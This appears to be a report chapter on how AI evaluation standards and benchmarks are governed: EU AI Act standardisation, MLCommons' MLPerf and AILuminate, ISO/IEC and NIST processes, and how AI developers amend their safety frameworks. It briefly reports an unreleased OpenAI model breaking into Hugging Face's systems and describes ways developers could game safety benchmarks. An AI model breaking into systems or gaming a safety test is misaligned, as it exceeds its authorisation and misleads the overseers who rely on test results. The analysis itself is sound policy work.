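By autumn 2025 most of JTC 21's drafts were far behind schedule, and the technical boards agreed on exceptional measures at a meeting on 14–16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes them. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

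Several members of the committee objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the international law firm CMS. Some drafters thought the faster process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. According to CMS, the drafts in question dealt with the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects closest to testing.

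CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They said the working groups would still see every draft, and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. They also said they had consulted their institutional partners and the EU-recognised organisations that represent groups such as consumers, workers and small firms.

This reply addresses access to the process better than influence over the text. Under the normal procedure, a national body can approve a draft in the enquiry, attach a list of corrections, and vote against the final version if JTC 21 ignores them. Without a formal vote, it must either reject the whole draft or accept a text it considers flawed. A pass mark that several countries wanted to change could then gain legal effect unchanged. CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would begin the next version immediately after publication,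 but did not promise to finish it by any date.

The time saved can still be considerable. If the enquiry on EN 18286 lasted the standard 12 weeks, it closed on 22 January 2026, 20 weeks before the formal vote closed. The vote took eight of those weeks, which left twelve for resolving comments and preparing the final text. EN 18286 went through a formal vote despite the October decision, so its drafters could act on comments before publication.

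By 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard published for the AI Act, and European Parliament Research listed the rest as under development. The Commission's standardisation request, M/613, expires on 28 February 2027. A draft would have had to enter enquiry by 11 October 2026 to finish both the enquiry and a formal vote by then, even with no time set aside for comments. A draft that skips the formal vote would have to enter enquiry by 6 December. For drafts that miss these dates, the Commission would probably have to extend the request or issue another.

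### What citation changes

After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission assesses it against the request and the law. EN 18286 passed this assessment and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, through its citation in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Its requirements did not change in the four months between the end of the formal vote and the citation, but only the citation could give companies the presumption of conformity.

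The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers, and the wording of the AI Act does not clearly extend it to EN 18286. Article 40 grants a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which covers matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. EN 18286 covers the duty to have a quality management system, which is in Article 17, part of Section 3. The Commission nevertheless requested and cited the standard, and a 2026 amendment to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections. EU lawmakers evidently assume that the presumption covers Article 17, but a court might have to confirm it.

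In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a cited standard formed part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. A builder had sued the supplier of crushed rock that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The standard for the rock came from a private association, but the Court reasoned in part that the Commission controls the process through its requests and citations. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish court in the contract dispute. By the same reasoning, a customer could still argue in court that an AI system was not what the seller had promised, even if the seller had followed a cited standard.

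Two non-profit organisations asked the European Commission for copies of four standards, on toys and on nickel in consumer goods. The Commission refused, largely to protect the copyright in them. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read rules that affect their legal position. In M/613, the Commission accepts that people may request access to the AI standards on the same basis. Standards bodies sell EN 18286, so the ruling matters to a researcher or customer who wants to check its contents without buying a copy.

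### Which standards contain tests

EN 18286 governs how a provider organises its work and is not an evaluation protocol. The contents list of the CEN draft includes clauses on responsibilities, documentation, suppliers, changes to AI systems and serious incidents. The clause closest to testing, on verification and validation, takes up about one of the draft's roughly 55 pages. The draft has no normative references, so a company can comply with it without applying a test from any other standard.

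If the invented chat system counted as high-risk, one provider could test it with the scorer that gave an unsafe rate of 20% and another with the scorer that gave 6%. Both could have a quality management system that met EN 18286, as long as each had planned and documented its tests properly.

Other JTC 21 drafts come closer to setting the tests. The second part of prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), the committee's framework for trustworthy AI, covers accuracy and robustness. The AI Standards Hub lists prEN 18283 as covering concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Two other projects cover methods for evaluating computer vision and natural language processing. None of these drafts had become a cited harmonised standard by late October 2026. According to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, JTC 21 has 18 published standards and 35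 under development, but many of these are reports or background standards that the Commission would not cite.

Even when finished, these drafts are unlikely to contain many performance thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for all kinds of AI cannot set thresholds that suit every sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define families of tests and the form of the evidence, and that sector-specific standards add the thresholds. For example, a standard for clinical decision support could take a general robustness test and set the minimum sensitivity for triage.

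Article 9 of the AI Act requires testing against metrics and thresholds that are defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose. Until sector standards exist, much of the choice of metrics and thresholds is left to the provider. A provider cannot set a threshold after seeing the results, but it could still set a lenient one beforehand, and anyone challenging it would have to argue that it is inappropriate.

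The largest gap in the standards is for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 55 calls for standardised protocols, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which can help them show compliance but gives no presumption of conformity.

### How the Commission can refuse, restrict or replace a standard

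The Commission can cite a standard, refuse to cite it, or cite it with restrictions that exclude certain clauses or uses from the presumption of conformity, but it cannot edit the standard itself. In January 2025, for instance, it cited the EN 18031 series on the cybersecurity of radio equipment but withheld the presumption from products that let users go without a password, which the standards allowed.

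A restriction on a standard can also determine who checks an AI system. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system may assess its own compliance if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. The provider must use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, if it has applied only some of the standards, or if no such standards exist and the Commission has not issued its own rules. If the Commission has restricted a standard, the provider needs the outside assessor only for the restricted part. When the Commission cites standards late or only in part, more of these systems need outside assessment, which raises providers' costs but may benefit others.

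National governments and the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, with a detailed explanation, if they believe a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then consults a committee or experts and decides whether to publish, restrict, maintain or withdraw the citation. An objection requires the Commission to decide but does not by itself block the standard. Companies, researchers and civil society groups cannot lodge one, so their best route is to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

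If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can replace their work with common specifications, technical rules that it adopts itself under Article 41. It must first have requested a harmonised standard. One of four things must then have gone wrong:

- CEN and CENELEC refused the request.
- They missed the deadline.
- Their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights.
- Their standards do not comply with the request.

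In addition, the Commission must not have cited any standard that covers the requirements, nor expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

CEN and CENELEC have already missed the deadline for accuracy, robustness and most of the other subjects in M/613. The Commission's power to act therefore depends mainly on what counts as a reasonable period, which the Commission itself judges first. It must inform a committee of national representatives and consult an advisory forum of outside interests, and a qualified majority of member states can block its draft. Countries with enough votes to block a standard in CEN might therefore face similar rules from the Commission a year later, and would have to win a different vote to stop them.

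Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications. For high-risk systems, common specifications also have a narrower scope than harmonised standards, covering only the requirements in Section 2. The Commission therefore could not have used them to replace EN 18286, the quality management standard, if the vote on it had failed.

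### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act largely because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
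| Systems in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments did not change the conditions for common specifications in Article 41. However, Article 40 now also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws at the same time. CEN and CENELEC can still refuse such a request.

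Regulation 2026/1744 also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes its assessment. Lawmakers reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary because the codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

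Under the final text, the new start dates for the high-risk rules are fixed, whatever progress JTC 21 makes on standards. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have linked the start to its own finding that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates, so the Commission could have brought the rules into force earlier if the standards were ready. If the test standards are late again, providers will have to show compliance without them, unless the Commission issues common specifications or the Parliament and the member states amend the Act again.

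## How industry consortia and international committees adopt benchmarks

Industry consortia publish their own tests without needing a government request or national vote. MLCommons runs the MLPerf benchmarks for computing speed and the AILuminate benchmarks for safety. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the safety benchmark, describes MLCommons as a non-profit that grew out of the MLPerf community in 2020. Its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies.

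MLCommons members can join any working group and help review results. Representatives of voting members can also chair working groups and elect the board (MLCommons, *Join Our Community*). Academics, individuals and small start-ups can join for free, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, and any person or organisation can become an affiliate with access to the open working groups.

### How MLPerf chooses a benchmark

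MLPerf has separate working groups for training and for inference (running a trained model), and each group decides which benchmarks to include in a round of results. The steps below come from the May 2024 rules, and weeks are counted back from the deadline for submitting results.

| Step | Weeks before | Who proposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: how many benchmarks the group can handle | 28 | Nobody yet | Working group |
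| Domain: which subject areas to add or drop | 26 | Members | Working group |
| Drafting | 24 | Task force | Task force |
| Outside review | 20 | Task force | Advisory board, which can approve, reject or ask for changes |
| Acceptance | About 20 | Task force, with the board's approval | Working group |

The working group tries to agree on domains by consensus in one or two meetings, and votes if it can't. It accepts the finished benchmark in the same way. Because the group sets its capacity before it reviews proposals, a good proposal can fail for lack of room. Under the 2024 rules, a group may add at most two benchmarks per round, and it aims for one or none. MLPerf Training v6.0 added two in June 2026, according to MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026).

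Outsiders have a chance to stop a benchmark only through the advisory board, which has a veto because the task force must revise its proposal until the board approves it. But MLPerf's rules let a working group replace the board with its own consensus, and they name the high-performance computing group as one that may do this. A group that would rather not have an outside check can therefore weaken it. Under the rules, groups should otherwise "try their hardest" to get opinions from people who do not submit results.

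According to the rules, a task force may need up to about two months, but the timetable leaves four weeks between the start of its work and the board's approval. The full process also takes longer than the typical six months between rounds, so work on the next round has to begin before the current one ends. Groups can ease the time pressure by choosing domains for several rounds at once. After acceptance, a separate calendar limits changes to the model and code.

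### Competitors as judges

A separate review committee meets after companies have submitted their results, hears objections and decides whether each result followed the rules. Its members are the chairs of the relevant working groups, MLCommons' executive director and board president, and representatives of every submitter. Normally, only the submitters' representatives can vote.

Buyers of AI hardware have no seats on the committee as buyers, and they cannot find out how it reached a decision because its meetings are closed and its deliberations and votes are confidential. Its decisions do not set precedents. If the committee allows a shortcut in one round, companies cannot count on it in the next unless the working group writes it into the rules.

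MLPerf members may vote on objections to their own results. The rules describe this as a "balance of interests", because competitors also sit on the committee. If a disputed shortcut moves one company from third place to first, that company will vote to keep its result, but the two it overtook have good reason to vote against it. Competitors also have the expertise to spot the shortcut, which a neutral panel might lack.

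The balance fails when the submitters' interests coincide. If five of nine submitters used the same shortcut, a simple majority has a reason to allow it. Allowing it would hurt the other four and buyers who expected the results to reflect ordinary use.

Safety tests make this problem worse because developers can all gain from an easier test. Suppose nine developers take a test that allows at most 10% unsafe answers. If the scorer counts any answer that engages with a harmful request as unsafe, two developers pass at 8% and seven fail. If it counts only answers with usable instructions, all nine pass. Seven developers gain from the change, and the other two cannot block it, since blocking it would take five votes under a simple majority rule and four under a two-thirds rule.

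The two safest developers might not object. They would lose an advantage over their rivals, but a certificate that all nine hold could still reassure customers and weaken the case for stricter regulation. The people unsafe answers might harm have no vote. Competition keeps a safety test strict only if enough developers already do well on it and expect customers to reward them for that.

### How AILuminate produces a grade

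AILuminate measures how often a general-purpose chat system gives an unacceptable answer to a single prompt. MLCommons developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency. It covers 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm, such as violent crime and self-harm, and five concern other harm, such as hate and breaches of privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context. An assessment standard defines each category and sets out how human raters should judge answers. Under this standard, medical advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong.

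Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts in English, half for practice and half for the official test. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and provides the rest on request, but it keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train their systems on them. It chose three outside suppliers from more than 25 organisations to write the prompts. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and another managed the process.

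A group of language models scores the answers. To train some of these models, MLCommons hired two companies whose staff labelled sample answers. Three people judged each sample, and the majority decided its label. Ghosh and colleagues do not disclose which models are in the group or how the group combines their outputs. With that information, a developer could use the same models to filter its own system's answers and get a perfect score without making the underlying system much safer.

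The grade compares a system's unsafe rate with that of a reference. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores. A system is "Good" if its unsafe rate is between half and one and a half times the reference. It is "Very Good" at half the reference or less, "Fair" at up to three times the reference, and "Poor" beyond that. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit of 0.1% unsafe answers.

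The grading standard can therefore change without a vote. Suppose the three best small open models have unsafe rates of 2%, 4% and 7%. The reference is 4%, and a commercial system at 5% is graded Good. If a new small open model is released with a rate of 1%, the reference falls to 2% and the same commercial system is graded Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would make good grades harder to earn. This depends on companies continuing to release safer small models, and some of those companies also have large systems that are graded against the reference.

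MLCommons describes the grade "Good" in one answer on its website as a "competitive" level of safety and in the next as the "minimum acceptable" level. A customer who follows the second description and uses Good as a pass mark accepts that the second-best small open model is safe enough, which may be a poor assumption for a children's service or a medical helpline.

Relative grades remove some of the incentive to make the test easier. If a more lenient scorer halved every system's unsafe rate, the reference rate would halve too, and no grade would change unless a system's rate fell to the 0.1% needed for Excellent. But a change that helped large commercial systems more than small open ones would still raise the commercial systems' grades.

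Scoring errors do not cancel out as completely. MLCommons designed the ensemble to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly marks many safe ones as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this affects grades much less because the reference has the same bias. In the invented case below, the scorer catches every unsafe answer but marks 3% of safe answers as unsafe.

| System | True unsafe rate | Grade on true rates | Measured rate | Grade on measured rates |
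|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | Good | 4.9% | Good |
| A | 1% | Very Good (0.5 times the reference) | 4.0% | Good (0.8 times) |
| B | 6% | Poor (3 times) | 8.8% | Fair (1.8 times) |

The scorer's errors move every system's score closer to the reference's, which lowers the safer system by one grade and raises the less safe one by the same amount. They also prevent any system from earning Excellent, since even a perfectly safe one would score 3%. Improving the scorer could therefore change which systems have a commercial advantage as much as changing the grade boundaries would, though it might look like routine maintenance.

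### Who approves the assessment standard

The working group on AI risk and reliability made AILuminate's design decisions, including the choice of hazards, by consensus. MLCommons' contractors were mainly responsible for business and infrastructure decisions. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* names the working group as the developer, and no separate body appears to have approved the standard. In effect, AILuminate was adopted when the group agreed on it and MLCommons published it.

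Anyone can join the group, whatever their education or experience. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, the group's chairs are Joaquin Vanschoren, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Peter Mattson, a Google engineer who is also president of MLCommons. People from more than 80 organisations have taken part. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists participants including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as universities and non-profits such as RAND and SaferAI.

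Open membership is a limited safeguard because a company can pay an engineer to attend every week, while a patients' group or a consumer charity may not be able to spare anyone. Version 1.0 also had no public comment period, which Ghosh and colleagues list among the benchmark's limitations. They add that a global team wrote the guidelines in line with US cultural norms. A European standard, by contrast, has to go through a public enquiry.

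Developers also had some influence over the first results. MLCommons selected the four companies of greatest public interest, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and let sponsors choose whether to be included. It worked with vendors to choose which of their models to test, usually one advanced model and one cheaper or more accessible one.

MLCommons answers concerns about conflicts of interest in AILuminate by pointing to its directors' legal duty to serve the organisation's mission, its open process and its use of several outside prompt suppliers, rather than by using MLPerf's balance argument. It also believes developers have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. These defences are reasonable against a test that favours one company but weaker against a test that is too easy for everyone, because an open group of developers can agree on an easy test in good faith, and a developer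 with a launch next month may not be thinking about the long term.

To protect the results, MLCommons prohibits developers from tuning a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and requires the version they advertise to match the one it tested. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban. Ghosh and colleagues also published a register of about fifty ways the benchmark could fail, with the remedies MLCommons had or had not adopted. For example, a licence prohibits training on the practice prompts, but MLCommons had not required developers to sign agreements to that effect. The register lists "Peter and Kurt", apparently Mattson and Kurt Bollacker of MLCommons, as the people who affirmed each entry. It is unusually frank, but an outside reviewer would make it more convincing.

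A developer that disputes its official grade can write to MLCommons, but it can't see which prompts its system failed. Keeping the prompts hidden protects the test but makes errors harder to prove. In MLPerf, competitors inspect one another's submissions, but they have no similar role here. An outside auditor with access to the hidden prompts and the ensemble could check for mistakes and leniency.

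### From benchmark to risk label

In February 2026, MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by a coalition that includes KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons says the program is meant to fill a gap left by ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that does not specify measurements for judging whether a model's risk is acceptable.

The programme has three parts. The first would let developers run private benchmarks before a release, with practice tests during development and an official test for verified results. The second is a risk label that would turn those results into a simple rating for managers and buyers. The third is a technical framework for adapting the benchmarks to other languages, regions and industries.

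The label could matter more than the benchmark, because procurement departments are more likely to require the label in a contract than to study unsafe rates in 12 categories. MLCommons already encourages organisations to refer to its benchmarks and labels when they assess vendors. Somebody will have to set the boundaries between ratings and decide how to treat a system that does well overall but badly on self-harm. MLCommons announced the label without naming a body to make these decisions. Risk and compliance professionals can register their interest and give feedback, but this does not give them a vote.

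The backers also have an interest in the result. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems that could carry the label, and KPMG sells assurance services. Their support makes people more likely to use the programme, and MLCommons needs money and technical help. But if the companies that pay for the programme also strongly influence the rating boundaries, the label will need an independent check before a regulator can rely on it.

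Two US organisations raised related concerns in September 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. That is overstated, because MLCommons chose most of the companies in its first results and ran a test they could not see. The criticism applies more to a service that developers request for their own models than to that first round.

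### Into ISO and IEC standards

A consortium's benchmark can gain wider authority if a formal standard refers to it. The main international route is SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence. MLCommons takes part as a technical contributor. National standards bodies control formal participation, so a researcher who wants to help draft a standard has to go through one of them.

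Under ISO and IEC rules, a national body, the committee's secretariat or an organisation with formal liaison status can propose a new project. National bodies vote on whether to start it, and experts they nominate write the draft. National bodies then comment on the draft and vote on the final text. For a full international standard, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against. MLCommons can argue for a benchmark in the drafting group, but it cannot approve the standard.

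According to MLCommons, two standards in the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. They are part 2, on testing techniques, and part 3, on verification and validation. The citations give the benchmarks prestige, but a company can follow either standard without running AILuminate. The national bodies' approval of the text also does not mean that they endorsed AILuminate's pass marks or its choice of prompts.

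Part 8, still in development when MLCommons described it, could have more influence. It covers benchmarking and quality assessment of generative AI systems that respond to prompts, including red teaming and safety evaluation, and is meant to address what makes a benchmark good. MLCommons is helping to write the standard while running benchmarks that people will judge by it. There is good reason to include the consortium, since few organisations have run tests on this scale. There is still a risk that MLCommons' own practices, such as using a hidden prompt set or grading relative to open models, will become general requirements.

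According to MLCommons, "standards are made by those in the room." National votes check their influence only if enough countries send people who understand the details.

MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, which will give guidance on applying the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard. MLCommons wants the guidance to show developers how to use benchmarks throughout a system's life, not just before release. A company already certified under ISO/IEC 42001 might then adopt AILuminate as the easiest way to show that it measures risk, even though no clause requires that test.

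A standard could go further and require anyone who claims to follow it to use a particular benchmark. Who controls later changes to the benchmark would then depend on whether the standard named a version. If it named AILuminate version 1.0, moving to a new version would need another decision by the national bodies, and the standard might rely on outdated prompts until then. If it named AILuminate without a version, MLCommons' working group could change the test for everyone who used the standard.

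Even then, the benchmark would have no legal effect in the EU unless JTC 21 took over the standard and the Commission cited it.

### NIST's zero drafts

In 2025, NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with public input and then passes to private standards bodies. AI testing and evaluation was one of the first topics, and NIST published an outline for comment in July 2025. NIST aims to let people contribute before formal drafting begins, including those without the time or money for years of committee meetings.

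NIST chooses the topics and decides what goes into a zero draft. Anyone can send comments, but nobody outside the agency votes on the text. NIST also runs an AI Consortium, which started in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. It launched with more than 200 member organisations, including leading AI developers. Members give technical advice under research agreements with NIST, but the agency makes the final decision on its own publications.

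A zero draft has no status as a standard. The private body that receives it can adopt it, rewrite it or set it aside. To reach SC 42, a draft would normally go through the American National Standards Institute, the private organisation that represents the United States in ISO, and then face the same national votes as any other proposal. A consumer group that persuaded NIST to include a strict test would have to defend the test again during this process, in meetings where the developers' engineers are more likely to have seats.

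## When a company or government institute can change the tests alone

A company that tests its own models can change the tests without anyone else's approval. The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks setting out which dangerous capabilities they look for, what level of capability counts as a threshold, and what they will do when a model reaches it. Each company writes and applies its own framework, and can rewrite it. Government institutes have similar freedom over their own tests, though they usually can't stop a model's release.

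### Who approves a change at three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the clearest amendment rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body set up to choose part of the board, but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current, next to marked-up copies of recent changes.

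Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Changes to the framework follow the same route. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since started a rewrite. OpenAI announced it in August 2026, after finding that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

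Google DeepMind added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.1 in April 2026. An analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
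| Approves changes | Board | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | Google, internally |
| Only advises | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group | Outside parties, where Google considers it appropriate or the law requires it |
| Publishes | Full text, change log, marked-up copies | Full text | Full text, dated versions |
| A rival's conduct can justify weaker safeguards | Yes | Yes, with conditions | Yes, in general terms, in version 2.0 (February 2025) |

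OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent ones. It must judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" on these grounds, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk. Google DeepMind's version 2.0, published two months earlier, is less specific and says that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In both cases, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether its rivals' safeguards fall short.

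### Changing the threshold, the test or the consequence

The invented chat system from the first section gave unsafe answers to 20% of requests and failed a 10% limit. Its developer could raise the limit to 25%, replace the scorer, or let a failing system launch with extra monitoring. The third change is the hardest to notice from outside because the test, the score and the failing result all stay the same.

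Anthropic's change log has examples of all three.

| Date | Change | Part affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An argument that the model is far enough from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Test |
| October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of every three, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power | Test |
| October 2024 | Ability to replicate autonomously triggers more testing, no longer stronger safeguards | Consequence |
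| May 2025 | Required security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Consequence |
| February 2026 | No general duty to hold back a model until safeguards are adequate | Consequence |
| April and July 2026 | New definitions of automated AI research | Threshold |
| May 2026 | New definition of help with novel biological and chemical weapons | Threshold |

Before October 2024, Anthropic's board was supposed to approve the tests in advance. The company dropped this requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often, which made board approval impractical. It also stopped requiring tests to include a margin of six times the computing power, arguing that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes left the board approving a policy that no longer named the tests.

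The same revision followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had broken its own rules. It had finished one set of tests three days late, replaced the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic prompting techniques, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and said the delay had improved the late tests. It then doubled the interval and relaxed or clarified the other rules. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the breaches, since outsiders would probably not have discovered a three-day delay, but it also decided for itself that the rules it had broken were at fault.

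Anthropic made the May 2025 change when it was about to have to meet the stricter security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. According to the change log, the earlier text excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that thefts by the few employees capable of them would add little to the risk, because the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model.

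#### How a definition moves several rules at once

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in five months. The company admits that the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, has been hard to define. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

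"Doubled" means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If a chip shortage would have cut the gain to threefold but AI tools keep it at ninefold, the tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, because 3 × 3 is 9. This does not meet the threshold in the July text, though, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend may continue, with AI making up for other slowdowns.

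This definition also determines which models count as "highly capable" elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Its remaining promises to delay development also depend on the term. Changing the threshold can therefore postpone an outside review and a pause, even if the clauses that require them stay the same.

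Companies can get some of the same effect without an amendment by deciding whether to require proof that a model has crossed a threshold or proof that it hasn't. Requiring proof that it hasn't is stricter, even if the threshold is the same. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and security testing when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level.

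### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Before version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now describes this as a promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The old text was slightly less absolute, because a footnote in version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic publicly acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

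Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, extensive logging of AI development and published risk reports. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally", and its promises to delay now depend on competitors.

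| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
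| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Anything else | To "strongly consider" a pause | No |

Anthropic's board approved the rewrite under the procedure described above. The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said the new policy improved transparency and accountability by introducing regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

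The roadmap has had some effect. In February Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as its bug bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and under the policy, roadmap goals are not hard commitments.

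The collective action argument is strongest when a pause by Anthropic would only give a less careful rival the lead. But the new promises to delay cover fewer cases than that argument requires. Suppose Anthropic and four competitors are all close to a highly capable model, and only three of the competitors have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise that depends on competitors' safety measures, even if a pause by Anthropic and the three careful competitors would have slowed the field considerably.

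Evidence about competitors may also be missing. If each of the four competitors has an independent 80% chance of showing strong measures, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. These numbers are invented, and real companies influence each other, but a condition that every competitor must meet becomes harder to satisfy with each new one. If all five companies adopted the same policy, each could be waiting for the others to go first. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and recommends that governments or other third parties eventually set and enforce the requirements.

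The new text does strengthen one check. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then inform the board and the trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes this provision. The trust can therefore veto a decision to proceed on those grounds, but the board could remove that veto by amending the policy without the trust's approval. An April revision also allowed the trust to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, and the board could remove those powers in the same way.

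#### The November statement

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

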